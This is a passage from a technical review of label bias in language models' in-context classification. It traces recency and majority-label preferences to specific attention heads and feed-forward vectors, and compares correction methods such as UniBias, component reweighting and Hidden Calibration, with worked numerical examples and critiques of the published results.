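| Individual biased heads | Llama-2 7B | One head follows the last example in both orders | How much that head contributes to the final answer |
| Tilted readers and opposing brakes | Three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters | Removing the brakes leaves the model following the last label | Why brakes develop, and how strong they are in other models |

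These accounts are compatible. Positional terms and similar encodings can explain why an attention head that reads the labels favours recent ones, and head 29 is an extreme example. Whether the model as a whole has a recency bias also depends on the components that counteract such heads, so finding a head that follows the last label does not show that the model's answers follow it too. If the strength of these components varies between models and prompt lengths, that could explain why some models show a strong recency bias and others almost none, although no one has tested this.

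Recency also changes the threshold for a majority label. Suppose the attention logit rises evenly by 0.6 nats from the first of the four restaurant reviews to the last, and nothing cancels it:

| Position of the negative review | Lead needed without the tilt | Lead needed with the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10 nats | 1.51 nats |
| Last | 1.10 nats | 0.71 nats |

Moving one review halves the lead that a reader needs to copy the right label, so the order of a few demonstrations can determine the answer even when the label counts stay the same.

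### Vanilla label bias in feed-forward vectors

Attention heads copy from the prompt, so a preference that exists whatever the prompt contains is more likely to come from the feed-forward layers. Because feed-forward vectors don't change with the input, Zhou and colleagues can use the logit lens to estimate a model's vanilla bias without running it on any text:

1. Multiply every feed-forward vector in the model by the output matrix.
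2. Keep the vectors that place a label token among their ten highest-scoring tokens.
3. Add up the logits that these vectors give to each label.

For a label *y* with output-matrix row $E_y$, the sum is

$$A(y) = \sum_{i \in T} E_y \cdot v_i$$

where *T* is the set of vectors kept in step 2. They call the result the *uncontextual accumulated FFN logits*. In Llama-2 7B, it was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and the model also predicted "positive" more often on SST-2 without demonstrations. With "good" and "bad" as the labels, both gaps were larger. With "satisfied" and "disappointed", both reversed.

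Three pairs of words are little evidence for this result, since three coin flips would match all three directions one time in eight. The sum also ignores the coefficients. A vector with a large logit for "positive" has almost no effect if its coefficient is near zero on restaurant reviews, and a negative coefficient reverses its effect. A better estimate would weight each vector by its average coefficient on unlabelled reviews. Still, the calculation needs no data, so it is an easy way to compare candidate label words. It might also predict the bias with demonstrations, since Guo and Yuan found that a model usually favours the same label with and without them.

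A single preference can have several sources. On multiple-choice science questions, Llama-2 7B tended to pick option A. Zhou and colleagues found that its feed-forward vectors favoured the token "A", and that one attention head favoured the first option even when the options were reordered. Since A normally comes first, the two effects add up, and removing only one would leave part of the preference.

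Feed-forward layers also hold knowledge that the task needs. The circuit study ran the same prompts with natural labels, such as "animal" for sentences about animals and "food" for sentences about food, and with those two labels exchanged. If $M_{\text{nat}}$ and $M_{\text{ex}}$ are the two margins, measured by what the demonstrations teach, then

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{nat}} + M_{\text{ex}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{nat}} - M_{\text{ex}}}{2}$$

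*R* is the part that follows the demonstrations, and *P* is the part that follows the meaning of the words. In Qwen the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so *R* was about 2.9 and *P* about 2.5. *P* favours "animal" for animals and "food" for food, unlike a vanilla bias, which favours the same word for both. But *P* depends heavily on feed-forward layers. Removing all but the last few reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with arbitrary ones. Switching off whole layers to remove a label preference would also destroy knowledge of what the words mean, which is a good reason to work with individual vectors.

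Natural labels also involve more attention heads. The set that reproduces Qwen's behaviour grew from 79 heads with arbitrary labels to 189 once the study added natural ones. The restaurant prompt uses real words, so the simpler circuit for "foo" and "bar" probably omits many of the heads that matter there. The 189 heads also worked fairly well in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, where they alone preserved 79% of *R*.

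### Components that always give the same label

How common are components with a fixed preference? Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, answered this by splitting the output into exact contributions from every attention head and every feed-forward layer. For the correct label *y* and the other label *y′*, the contributions to the margin are

$$\text{margin} = \sum_j g_j, \qquad g_j = \frac{\big(\gamma \odot (E_y - E_{y'})\big) \cdot z_j}{\rho}$$

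where $z_j$ is what component *j* adds to the hidden state at the last token, γ is the fixed scaling vector of the final normalisation, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The number ρ is the root-mean-square size of the full hidden state. The normalisation divides every component's output by the same ρ, so the contributions add up to the model's own margin, apart from a small contribution from the input embedding.

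This makes it possible to treat each component as a classifier and see which label it would choose alone. Chang and colleagues did so for four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on eight tasks, with three or four balanced demonstrations in shuffled order and 2,000 balanced test examples per task. On average, this share of components chose the same label for every test example:

| Model | Label-biased components |
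|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 26.4% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 22.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% |

In Llama-2-7B, roughly 300 of 1,056 components are label-biased. Some of these biases are very rigid. When every demonstration was positive, the most biased component still predicted "negative" for the whole test set, and the reverse happened when every demonstration was negative.

The percentages overstate the problem in one respect, because they count components regardless of how much each contributes. A head that adds 0.001 nats to "positive" every time counts as much as one that adds 0.5. Fixed preferences can also cancel out. If three components add 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 nats to "positive" on every query, all three are label-biased, but together they shift the answer by only 0.1. Accuracy depends on this net shift, which the share of biased components doesn't measure. A component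 that always picks "positive" may also carry useful information, if it favours "positive" by 0.5 nats for compliments and only 0.1 for complaints.

Other components do far worse than chance. On SST-2, the worst component in Llama-2-7B was right just 12.1% of the time. It distinguishes the classes but pushes the model toward the wrong one, so reversing its choices would give 87.9% accuracy, well above the full model's 75.8%. The 87.9% is slightly inflated because Chang and colleagues picked the component using the test set.

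They examined the five least accurate heads in that model. Three of them attended mainly to the four label tokens, and for more than 70% of test reviews they gave more attention to the correct label than to the wrong one. But the more such a head attended to "positive", the more it lowered that label's logit (correlations of −0.97, −0.96 and −0.89). In these heads, the query and key matrices directed attention to the right demonstrations, but the value and output matrices lowered the logit of the label attended to. The brakes in the circuit study behave similarly. On other tasks, the least accurate heads mostly attended to question marks, line breaks or the start of the text, so this explanation doesn't cover every inaccurate head.

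A head with low accuracy therefore shouldn't necessarily be removed. Someone who ranks heads by accuracy alone could remove one that counteracts the recency bias, which would make the bias stronger. Attention patterns alone could also be misleading, because the same head could appear to retrieve useful information from the prompt.

### Tracing a bias in five steps

The methods in these studies combine into a procedure for a particular model and prompt:

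1. Build pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.
2. Compute every component's contribution to the label logits on both.
3. For the components that change most, or lean most, check how much attention they give to each label position.
4. Remove them, and compare the effect with that of removing random heads.
5. Repeat the test on new prompts.

The choice of pair determines which bias the test can detect. The *lean* is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative", averaged over equal numbers of complaints and compliments. A model without label bias has a lean near zero.

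| Suspected bias | Difference between the prompts | Evidence of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-label | A "negative" demonstration replaces a "positive" one in the same position | The lean towards "positive" shrinks |
| Recency | Two demonstrations with different labels trade places | The lean follows the last label |
| Vanilla | The two label words trade places in all demonstrations | Part of the lean stays with the same word |

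For the restaurant prompt, the recency test would swap the first and fourth reviews along with their labels. The two reviews should have the same number of tokens so that every position lines up. A control pair that replaces one review with another of the same class shows how much the margin moves when nothing relevant has changed.

With arbitrary labels, the vanilla test works even for a single query. Suppose the logit of "foo" minus the logit of "bar" is +0.9, and becomes −0.3 when the labels are swapped in the demonstrations. The swap reverses the sign of the demonstrations' effect but doesn't change the model's preference for one word over the other. The preference is therefore half the sum of the two values, (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3 nats, and the demonstrations account for the other 0.6. With real words, the half-sum for one query also includes the effect of their meaning, which cancels only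 in an average over both classes.

The contributions in step 2 should add up to the model's own margin. In the circuit study, the average discrepancy was about 0.05 nats, and a much larger one would suggest a mistake in the code. The calculation credits whichever component wrote to the logits last, so a label bias that shows up in a late head may have started much earlier in the model. In Qwen, heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats of the 0.68-nat margin and the layers with the main readers contributed only 0.14, even though the late heads partly pass on what the readers collected.

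Patching can locate the earlier source, provided it is limited to some of the layers, or to keys or values alone. If two prompts differ only at the label tokens, copying those tokens' keys and values from one run into the other at every layer must exactly reproduce the answer of the run they came from. This would happen even in a network with random weights, so it doesn't show where a trained model stores the label.

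In step 3, a head follows position if its attention stays on the last position in both orders of the demonstrations, and it follows the label if its attention moves with "positive". Comparing the head's attention with its contribution from step 2 then shows whether it copies the label or writes against it.

Step 4 should replace each head's output with its average over similar prompts, and the random heads should come from the same layers. The choice of prompts strongly affects the result. In one test, the circuit study kept only the chosen heads and replaced the other heads' outputs with those from a second prompt, which turned out to be the same prompt with a different pair of label words. Using another prompt with the same label words instead changed the result from 0.49 nats above the intact model to 0.28 nats below it. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, keeping the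 chosen heads worked no better than keeping random heads or none.

Researchers should also remove suspected components as a group, since the suppressing components in Llama-3.2-3B were almost undetectable when removed one at a time. They should report the bias separately for each order or label count, because the average margin can improve while the bias gets worse.

The new prompts in step 5 guard against choosing heads that ranked highly by luck. Some should use different templates, because Chang and colleagues found that the accuracies of individual components correlated at 0.80 on average between different sets of demonstrations, but at only 0.34 between randomly chosen templates. A head that causes recency bias when the template puts "Sentiment:" after each review may have little effect when the template uses "Is this review positive or negative?" instead.

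## Correcting label bias by changing attention heads and feed-forward vectors

Once researchers have traced a bias to particular components, they can try to change those components. The four methods below change what attention heads and feed-forward vectors contribute, whereas contextual calibration only rescales the model's output.

| Method | What it changes | Data needed | Do later layers receive the change? |
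|---|---|---|---|
| UniBias | Sets selected heads and feed-forward vectors to zero | 20 examples per class, or about 40 per class without labels | Yes |
| Attention rescaling | Strengthens one label, or removes position information, in 12 heads | Labelled prompts to find the heads | No |
| Anchor re-weighting | Multiplies the attention on each label token in every head | Four labelled examples per class, plus the demonstrations | Yes |
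| Component reweighting | Multiplies each component's direct contribution to the label logits | 12 or 24 labelled examples, including the demonstrations | No |

The user can calculate the exact effect of changing only the label logits, but can't work out in advance the effect of changing an attention head or feed-forward vector that feeds into later layers, because the change can alter what those layers do.

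### Masking biased components with UniBias

UniBias removes components that push towards the same label whatever the query is. For a given prompt, Zhou and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect a support set of 20 examples per class.
2. Run the prompt with each example as the query. Save every attention head's output at the last token and every feed-forward vector's coefficient.
3. Multiply the head outputs and the feed-forward vectors by the output matrix, and keep only the logits of the label tokens.
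4. Test each component against three criteria, each with its own threshold.
5. Mask the components that meet all three, by setting the head's output or the vector's coefficient to zero.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for a grid of thresholds, and keep the combination that gives the most balanced average label logits.

For a feed-forward vector with label logits $g_1, \ldots, g_c$, average logit $\bar g$, and coefficients *m* across the examples, the three criteria are

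$$\text{relatedness: } \sum_j g_j > t_1 \qquad \text{bias: } \frac{1}{c}\sum_j (g_j - \bar g) > t_2 \qquad \text{low variance: } \frac{\sigma(m)}{\mu(m)} < t_3$$

where σ is the standard deviation and μ the mean.

The bias criterion can't work as printed because it adds up deviations from an average, which always sum to zero. For example, if a vector gives "positive" a logit of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the deviations are +0.4 and −0.4. The paper's text describes the criterion as the deviation of each label's logit from the average. Taking absolute values before adding would measure this, but so would squaring, on a different scale. Anyone reproducing the method should check which quantity the released code computes before choosing thresholds.

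The other two criteria also have gaps. A vector that adds 0.9 to "positive" and subtracts 0.9 from "negative" is strongly biased, but its logits sum to zero, so it fails the relatedness test at any positive threshold. If a vector's average coefficient is negative, the ratio in the third criterion is also negative, so the vector passes as "low variance" however much its coefficient varies.

An attention head's label logits change with the query, so the third criterion uses the logits themselves instead of a coefficient. It averages the ratio σ/μ over the labels, weighting each label by its mean logit. This simplifies to

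$$\frac{\sum_j \sigma_j}{\sum_j \mu_j} < t_3$$

A head therefore meets the criterion if its label logits vary little compared with their total size.

The threshold search needs few tests because many combinations of thresholds select the same set. For feed-forward vectors on SST-2, 80 combinations produced only four different sets to test. The search uses the support set's labels only to balance the classes, so about twice as many unlabelled examples worked equally well on balanced datasets. If 80% of the restaurant's reviews were compliments, however, an unlabelled search would treat part of that real majority as a bias and try to remove it. After the search, the masked model runs as fast as the original.

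### UniBias against output-level corrections

Zhou and colleagues tested UniBias on 12 datasets covering sentiment, topics, entailment, word meaning and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had one demonstration per class, and they repeated every test with five sets of demonstrations. They compared it with contextual calibration, domain-context calibration and *prototypical calibration*, which fits a statistical model to the output probabilities of 200 examples per class. These are the average accuracies in percent:

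| Model | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | UniBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 67.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 72.5 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |

The gains varied across datasets. On the 7B model, accuracy rose by about 7 to 8 points on each of three datasets (SST-2, SST-5 and TREC), which together account for just over half of the average improvement. On the 13B model, the largest gain was on COPA, a reasoning dataset, where accuracy rose from 67.5% to 83.2%. COPA's test set has only 100 questions, and excluding it reduces the average improvement from 3.0 points to 1.8. On AGNews, masking lowered the 13B model's accuracy slightly, from 89.1% to 88.7%.

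Output-level corrections often came close to UniBias. On SST-2, UniBias raised the 7B model from 87.2% to 94.5%, while domain-context calibration reached 94.2%. Choosing the best of the three output corrections for each dataset would have given the 7B model an average of 70.1%, almost the same as UniBias. That choice would require labelled examples in practice, so the comparison favours the output corrections. Still, it suggests that someone who can see only the output probabilities could get most of the benefit of masking on this model.

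UniBias also made accuracy more stable. On SST-2, the standard deviation across demonstration sets fell from 6.0 points to 0.6. When Zhou and colleagues varied the choice of demonstrations, their order and the template, accuracy ranged over 8 to 26 points without correction and less than 4 after masking. But UniBias looks for biased components separately for each prompt, so these results don't show that a mask found for one order of the demonstrations would work for another.

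In the 7B model, masking only the heads gave an average of 69.7%, and masking only the feed-forward vectors gave 68.4%. On TREC and SST-5, nearly all the improvement came from the heads. On SST-2, either change alone gave about 94.2%, and both together gave only 0.3 points more. The model probably had one overall bias towards a label, and masking either kind of component shifted its predictions by roughly the amount needed to correct it. If the heads and feed-forward vectors had caused separate errors, masking both should have helped more.

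Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that takes less compute because it skips the search. It masks the same eight heads on every task, chosen because they had often been found to be biased. One is head 29 in layer 16, which follows the last label. Masking the eight heads raised average accuracy over six datasets from 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 74.8% for the full method. This is encouraging, but it isn't a clean test on new tasks, because MMLU was one of the six datasets and also one of those on which they had counted biased heads.

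### Rescaling attention to labels and positions

Yu and Ananiadou correct majority-label and recency bias separately, using the 12 heads that they found to control "foo" and "bar". For majority-label bias, they take what each head copies from the positions of the rarer label and add a little more of it to the final hidden state:

$$h' = h + a \sum_{\text{heads}} \; \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{rarer label}} \alpha_p \cdot vo_p, \qquad a = 0.03 \times \frac{n_{\text{more}}}{n_{\text{fewer}}}$$

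Here $n_{\text{more}}$ and $n_{\text{fewer}}$ are the numbers of demonstrations for the two labels. The restaurant prompt has three "positive" labels and one "negative", so *a* would be 0.09, and the heads' "negative" signal would be increased by 9% before reaching the final hidden state. Counting the labels takes no extra data, but to find the heads, Yu and Ananiadou used 1,000 labelled prompts from each of five datasets. Those heads are specific to the labels "foo" and "bar", so the restaurant prompt would need a new search.

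The test for majority-label bias removes one "foo" or one "bar" demonstration from a balanced prompt and adds up the two resulting changes in accuracy, so a smaller total means less bias. The paper's headline figure, a 22% reduction in this total, is the average of 29.1% for Llama-7B and 14.9% for GPT-J. The total fell from about 14 points to 10 in Llama-7B and from 5 to 4 in GPT-J. On financial news, GPT-J's total rose from 4 points to 6. The effects in GPT-J are so small that rounding matters, and the paper's rounded figures for each dataset would give a reduction of about 24% instead of 14.9%.

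For recency bias, they remove the positional term when computing attention in the same 12 heads, then add the recalculated outputs to the final hidden state. This reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across four orders of the demonstrations by 23.4% in Llama-7B (from an average of 31 points to 24) and by 10.6% in GPT-J (from 38 to 34). The two reductions average to the headline figure of 17%. The order of the demonstrations still had a very large effect on accuracy.

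Both figures measure how much accuracy varies, and a method can reduce that variation without making the model more accurate. The results support the idea that these heads contribute to both biases, but they are weak evidence for using the method to correct them.

### Learning how much attention each label should get

*Anchor re-weighting* replaces the fixed strengthening factor with learned ones. ("Anchors" is Wang, Li and colleagues' term for the label tokens in the demonstrations.) They compare attention to logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features and a constant for each class. Attention scores depend on how well the query matches each label token, but they have no such constant. The method adds one, $\beta_i$ for label *i*, by multiplying the attention from the last token to that label's position:

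$$\hat{A}(q, p_i) = e^{\beta_i} A(q, p_i)$$

where *q* is the last position in the prompt and $p_i$ is the position of label *i*. Every head in every layer has its own set of constants. The multiplication comes after the softmax, so raising the attention on one label doesn't lower it on other tokens.

In the earlier calculation for the restaurant prompt, "negative" received only 40% of a head's label attention despite a lead of 0.7 nats. Setting β = ln 3 for "negative" and zero for "positive" would triple the attention on "negative" relative to "positive", changing the ratio from 40:60 to 120:60, or two to one. A lead of 0.7 nats would produce about the same ratio if each label appeared once.

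Wang, Li and colleagues tested the method on GPT2-XL, with one demonstration per class and four extra labelled examples per class for training. They kept the demonstrations fixed and trained the constants by gradient descent for ten passes over the extra examples. For a fair comparison, they also tried using the extra examples as ordinary demonstrations. These are average accuracies in percent over five random seeds:

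| Dataset | One demonstration per class | Five per class | Anchor re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 90.1 |
| TREC | 57.6 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| AGNews | 73.3 | 52.5 (three per class) | 81.9 |
| EmoC (emotions) | 15.4 | 9.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 51.9 | 46.9 | 68.6 |

The average gain of 16.7 points is the largest among the four methods, but the starting point was very low. On EmoC, which has four classes, the uncorrected model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. On TREC, the method was only half a point better than using the same examples as demonstrations.

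Part of the improvement may have little to do with attention. GPT2-XL has 1,200 heads, so with two labels the method learns 2,400 constants from eight extra examples. Learning one constant per label and adding it to the output logits might have corrected much of the bias, but Wang, Li and colleagues didn't test this. The constants are also trained for one set of demonstrations, so a system that picks new demonstrations for each query would have to retrain them or reuse them without knowing whether they transfer.

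### Reweighting each component's label logits

Chang and colleagues made the comparison that the anchor study lacks. Their method starts from the exact decomposition in the previous section. If $g_j(y)$ is what component *j* adds to the logit of label *y*, then *component reweighting* replaces the plain sum with a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{logit}(y) = \sum_j g_j(y) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{logit}_w(y) = \sum_j w_j \, g_j(y)$$

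A weight of 1 leaves a component as it is, and a weight of 0 removes its direct contribution. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 12 or 24 labelled examples. Use three or four as demonstrations and keep the rest for training.
2. Run the prompt once with each training example as the query, and save every component's contribution to the label logits.
3. Set all weights to 1, then adjust them by gradient descent to minimise the loss below.
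4. For a new query, apply the weights and choose the label with the highest weighted logit.

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P_w(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term rewards high probability on the correct labels. The second, with λ = 0.1, pulls weights towards zero so that the method relies on fewer components. Step 3 uses only the saved numbers, so training takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

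The stricter baseline, a *trained calibration*, uses the same split of examples but learns only one factor per label, which it applies to the output probabilities. These are average accuracies in percent over eight tasks, for 24 labelled examples:

| Model | 3–4 demonstrations | 24 demonstrations | Trained calibration | Component reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
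| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

Component reweighting beats ordinary prompting with the same 24 examples by 1.6 to 6.0 points, but it beats trained calibration by only 0.5 to 2.1 points. Its advantage over calibration is smallest on the two models that were most accurate to begin with. In three of the four models, calibration therefore achieves most of the improvement over ordinary prompting with one number per label. Chang and colleagues report that reweighting's advantage over calibration is statistically significant for every model. But their test treats 120 runs per model as independent, although many share a task, a template or a set of demonstrations, so the p-values somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence.

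The method helps most where ordinary prompting is unstable. On AGNews with Llama-2-7B, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 88.1% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 20 points to 2. It can also reduce accuracy. On RTE, the same model scored 71.9% with 24 demonstrations and 70.0% with reweighting, and on SST-2, Llama-3-8B fell from 92.2% to 91.6%.

The method could overfit, since it trains weights for Llama-2-7B's 1,056 components on about 20 examples. Chang and colleagues tested it on a version of the model with random parameters. Accuracy on SST-2 was 51.4%, about chance, so the method can't build a classifier out of arbitrary activations. Component accuracies also change a lot between templates, so the weights probably need retraining whenever the template changes.

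### Masking, subtracting and reweighting on one example

Suppose an invented model has three components. The numbers show how much each adds to the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative":

| Component | Complaint | Compliment |
|---|---|---|
| A, always favours "positive" | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| B, responds to the review | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| C, always favours "negative" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +0.1 | +0.9 |

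A total above zero means that the model answers "positive", so it gets the complaint wrong. Component A is the obvious suspect, but the different corrections have different results:

| Correction | Complaint | Compliment |
|---|---|---|
| Mask A | −0.9 | −0.1 (wrong) |
| Subtract A's average | −0.9 | −0.1 (wrong) |
| Mask A and C | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Subtract every component's average | −0.4 | +0.4 |
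| Reweight A by 0.5, B by 2 and C by 1 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Masking A replaces an average bias of 0.5 towards "positive" with one of 0.5 towards "negative". Subtracting A's average has the same effect, since A never varies. The two methods would differ for a component that adds 1.2 for compliments and 0.8 for complaints, because only subtracting the average would keep the useful difference of 0.4 between the classes.

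Subtracting every component's average corrects the bias, but it doesn't require any knowledge of the components. Their contributions add up to the total, so removing all the averages is the same as subtracting the model's average lean of 0.5 from its output. A user could get the same result with about the same data by moving the cut-off between the labels. Reweighting can also widen the difference between complaints and compliments, which moving the cut-off can't do. Doubling B increases this difference from 0.8 to 1.6, which would help on queries where another component adds noise.

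UniBias might not find the pair A and C. If C works by lowering the logit of "positive", its label logits have a negative sum and it fails the relatedness criterion. The search could then mask only A, which would leave a lean as large as the original one. Masking A would therefore not improve the search's result, and the bias would stay. This outcome is still better than that of choosing components by their individual bias, which would mask A even though the overall lean wouldn't shrink.

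The example covers only direct contributions. In a real model, masking A would also change the input to later layers, which might change how much B and C contribute.

### When a biased component offsets another

Component C is harmless in the example because it partly cancels A. The opposing heads similarly cancel recency bias, which depends on the order of the demonstrations, so they are easy to misjudge from a single prompt. Suppose one head adds 0.6 to whichever label came last and another subtracts 0.5 from it. If "positive" is last, the second head lowers "positive" by 0.5 for every query. It seems to have a fixed preference for "negative", but it would favour "positive" if "negative" came last.

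Masking it for being label-biased would raise the last label's advantage from 0.1 to 0.6. That would outweigh a contribution of 0.4 from the review itself, so the model would misclassify any review whose correct label differed from the last label in the prompt.

A pruning experiment by Chang and colleagues shows that removing apparently harmful components can backfire. In Llama-2-7B, they zeroed the 50 components (about 5%) with the lowest individual accuracy:

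| Components removed | SST-2 | RTE | MNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 68.9 | 34.4 | 70.0 |
| 50 least accurate | 72.3 | 65.4 | 35.7 | 72.6 |
| 50 most accurate | 53.4 | 57.8 | 34.3 | 26.8 |

Removing the least accurate components lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on SST-2 and RTE and raised it by 1.3 and 2.6 points on the other two tasks. These differences are small compared with the variation between prompts, which reached 20 points on AGNews. They are also averages over shuffled demonstrations, so they don't show whether the model became more sensitive to demonstration order. Still, some of the removed components probably offset other components or supply information that later layers use, because removing them should have helped on all four tasks if they only pushed towards wrong answers.

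UniBias's results suggest that masking usually does more good than harm when components are selected based on the model's overall bias toward certain labels. But only the query varies across its support set, so the search can't distinguish components that always favor one label from those that respond to the last demonstration. A simple change would be to run the support set with the demonstrations in several orders, with each label last equally often, and mask a component only if it favors the same label in every order. Component reweighting could be trained on the same mix of orders, so that the weights don't depend on where a label happened to appear.

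## Classifying from hidden states instead of label probabilities

The methods in the previous section all change what the model's components contribute. Another approach keeps the rest of the model unchanged and replaces only the last step, in which the output matrix turns the hidden state into label logits. That step uses one fixed direction per label word, and the direction for "positive" may not be a good one for classifying restaurant reviews. If the hidden state separates the classes along another direction, a rule fitted to a few labelled reviews can find it.

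### Hidden Calibration step by step

Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, propose a very simple rule of this kind, which they call Hidden Calibration:

1. Collect a calibration set of labelled texts, 16 per class.
2. Put each text in a few-shot prompt as the query, run the model, and save the last layer's hidden state at the last token.
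3. Average the saved states of each class. This gives one mean vector $\bar h_y$ per label *y*.
4. For a new query, run a prompt in the same format and choose the label with the nearest mean:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_y \|h - \bar h_y\|$$

For the restaurant task, this takes 32 labelled reviews, 32 extra runs of the model and two stored vectors. After that, each query takes one ordinary run and two distance calculations. Cosine similarity worked about as well as distance on the two models tested with both.

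With two classes, the rule chooses "positive" when

$$(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-) \cdot h > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\bar h_+\|^2 - \|\bar h_-\|^2\right)$$

The model's own rule has the same form, with $E_+ - E_-$ as the direction and zero as the cut-off. Hidden Calibration replaces both with values estimated from labelled examples.

The label words still appear in the demonstrations, but their rows in the output matrix no longer affect the prediction, so labels can have any number of tokens. Corrections that use label probabilities need an extra step to handle multi-token labels. For example, the method in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* computes the probability of each complete label before correcting it.

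### Why shifting a threshold can fail

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, *x* and *y*. Positive reviews have a mean of (1, 3) and negative ones a mean of (1, 1). In both classes the values follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for *x* and 0.5 for *y*. The output matrix reads the direction (1, 0.2), so the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative" is

$$s = x + 0.2y$$

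The average score is 1.6 for positive reviews and 1.2 for negative ones, and the standard deviation within each class is √(1² + 0.2² × 0.5²), or about 1.005. The classes differ by 0.4 on a scale where individual reviews vary by 1. With equal numbers of each class, the results are:

| Rule | Says "positive" when | Positive reviews right | Negative reviews right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw label logits | *s* > 0 | 94% | 12% | 53% |
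| Best shifted threshold | *s* > 1.4 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Nearest mean | *y* > 2 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Moving the threshold removes the label bias, since both classes then have the same error rate, but it barely improves accuracy because the score consists almost entirely of *x*, which is unrelated to the class. Classifying by the nearest class mean is unaffected by *x* because both means have the same value of *x*.

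Contextual calibration can't exceed 58% either, because with two labels it only moves the threshold. Cho, Sakai and colleagues write that it rotates the boundary between the classes, so the case against output corrections is stronger than they claim.

The nearest mean isn't always the best rule, because it ignores how noisy each direction is. If the positive mean were (3, 3) instead of (1, 3), both *x* and *y* would help identify the class, but nearest-mean accuracy would fall from 98% to 96% because the rule would give the noisy *x* as much weight as *y*. A classifier that weighted each number by its reliability would reach about 99%.

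### Results on ten datasets

Cho, Sakai and colleagues tested Hidden Calibration on six models with 1.6 to 34 billion parameters and ten datasets covering topics, sentiment, emotion, hate speech and entailment. They used 512 test examples per dataset and repeated each experiment five times. All the corrections received the same number of calibration examples, although some of them ignored the labels. These are the macro-F1 scores for four of the models, averaged over the ten datasets, with four demonstrations per prompt:

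| Model | No correction | Domain-context calibration | Batch calibration | Nearest neighbours on output probabilities | Hidden Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30.5 | 38.7 | 41.7 | 37.9 | 47.4 |
| Llama 2 6.9B | 38.3 | 41.6 | 44.0 | 51.4 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 51.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.7 | 40.3 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 59.5 |

OPT-2.7B's score rose about as much, from 43.5 with the best alternative to 54.3. Llama 2 34B's score with eight demonstrations rose from 57.4 to 69.2. Its published averages for one and four demonstrations are identical, which must be a copying error. The paper's headline improvement of about 20% is relative to the strongest alternative, and the absolute gain is between 6 and 12 points.

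Hidden Calibration's lead over the uncorrected model is much larger, but much of it comes from weak prompts. On AGNews, uncorrected Llama 2 13B scored 9.2, about the same as giving every article the same label (10.0 with four balanced classes), while Hidden Calibration scored 80.8. AGNews alone accounts for more than a third of Hidden Calibration's average gain over the uncorrected 13B model. Yet in Zhou's UniBias experiments, the same model reached 89.1% accuracy on AGNews without any correction, using a different prompt and one demonstration per class.

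The template may partly explain the low label accuracy, because it formatted each demonstration as "Input: … Label: …" and didn't describe the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) reports that the scores of the four AGNews labels in a Llama 3.1 base model were hundreds of times higher with an instruction than with a minimal prompt. Demonstrations also raise these scores, so an instruction probably has a smaller effect in a few-shot prompt. Another template is still worth trying before fitting a new read-out if label accuracy is near chance.

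On two-label film reviews, the task most like the restaurant prompt, Hidden Calibration often scored lower than simpler corrections. With four demonstrations, Llama 2 13B scored 91.8 without correction, 92.5 with domain-context calibration and 91.4 with Hidden Calibration. With eight, Llama 2 34B scored 88.7, 92.1 and 84.8, in the same order. When the label words already provide a good direction, estimating a new one from 32 examples mostly adds noise.

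The method did best on tasks with several classes. On TREC, which has six question types, Hidden Calibration scored 55.9 to 75.6 depending on the model, and no other method exceeded 56.8 on any model. Results were much worse on a dataset of forum posts in which 87% of the texts belonged to one class. Hidden Calibration scored below the uncorrected model for three of the six models, and the uncorrected models did little more than name the largest class. The nearest-mean rule ignores how common each class is. Rare classes also increase the labelling needed for the calibration set. The rarest class in this dataset made up 0.7% of the texts, so finding 16 examples of it means labelling about 2,300 texts at random.

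### Measuring the overlap between classes

A low score could come from a badly placed threshold or from a direction that mixes the classes. Cho, Sakai and colleagues separated these explanations by measuring how much the classes overlap. For each pair of labels, they projected the hidden states onto the direction that a method uses, estimated a smooth density for each class, and computed the area the two densities share:

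$$S = \int \min\big(p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\big)\, ds$$

An overlap of 0 means the scores separate the classes perfectly, and 1 means they don't separate them at all. For two equally common classes, no rule based on that score can have an error rate below *S*/2. In the two-number example, the overlap is 0.84 along the output direction and 0.05 along the line between the means, so the minimum error rates are 42% and 2%.

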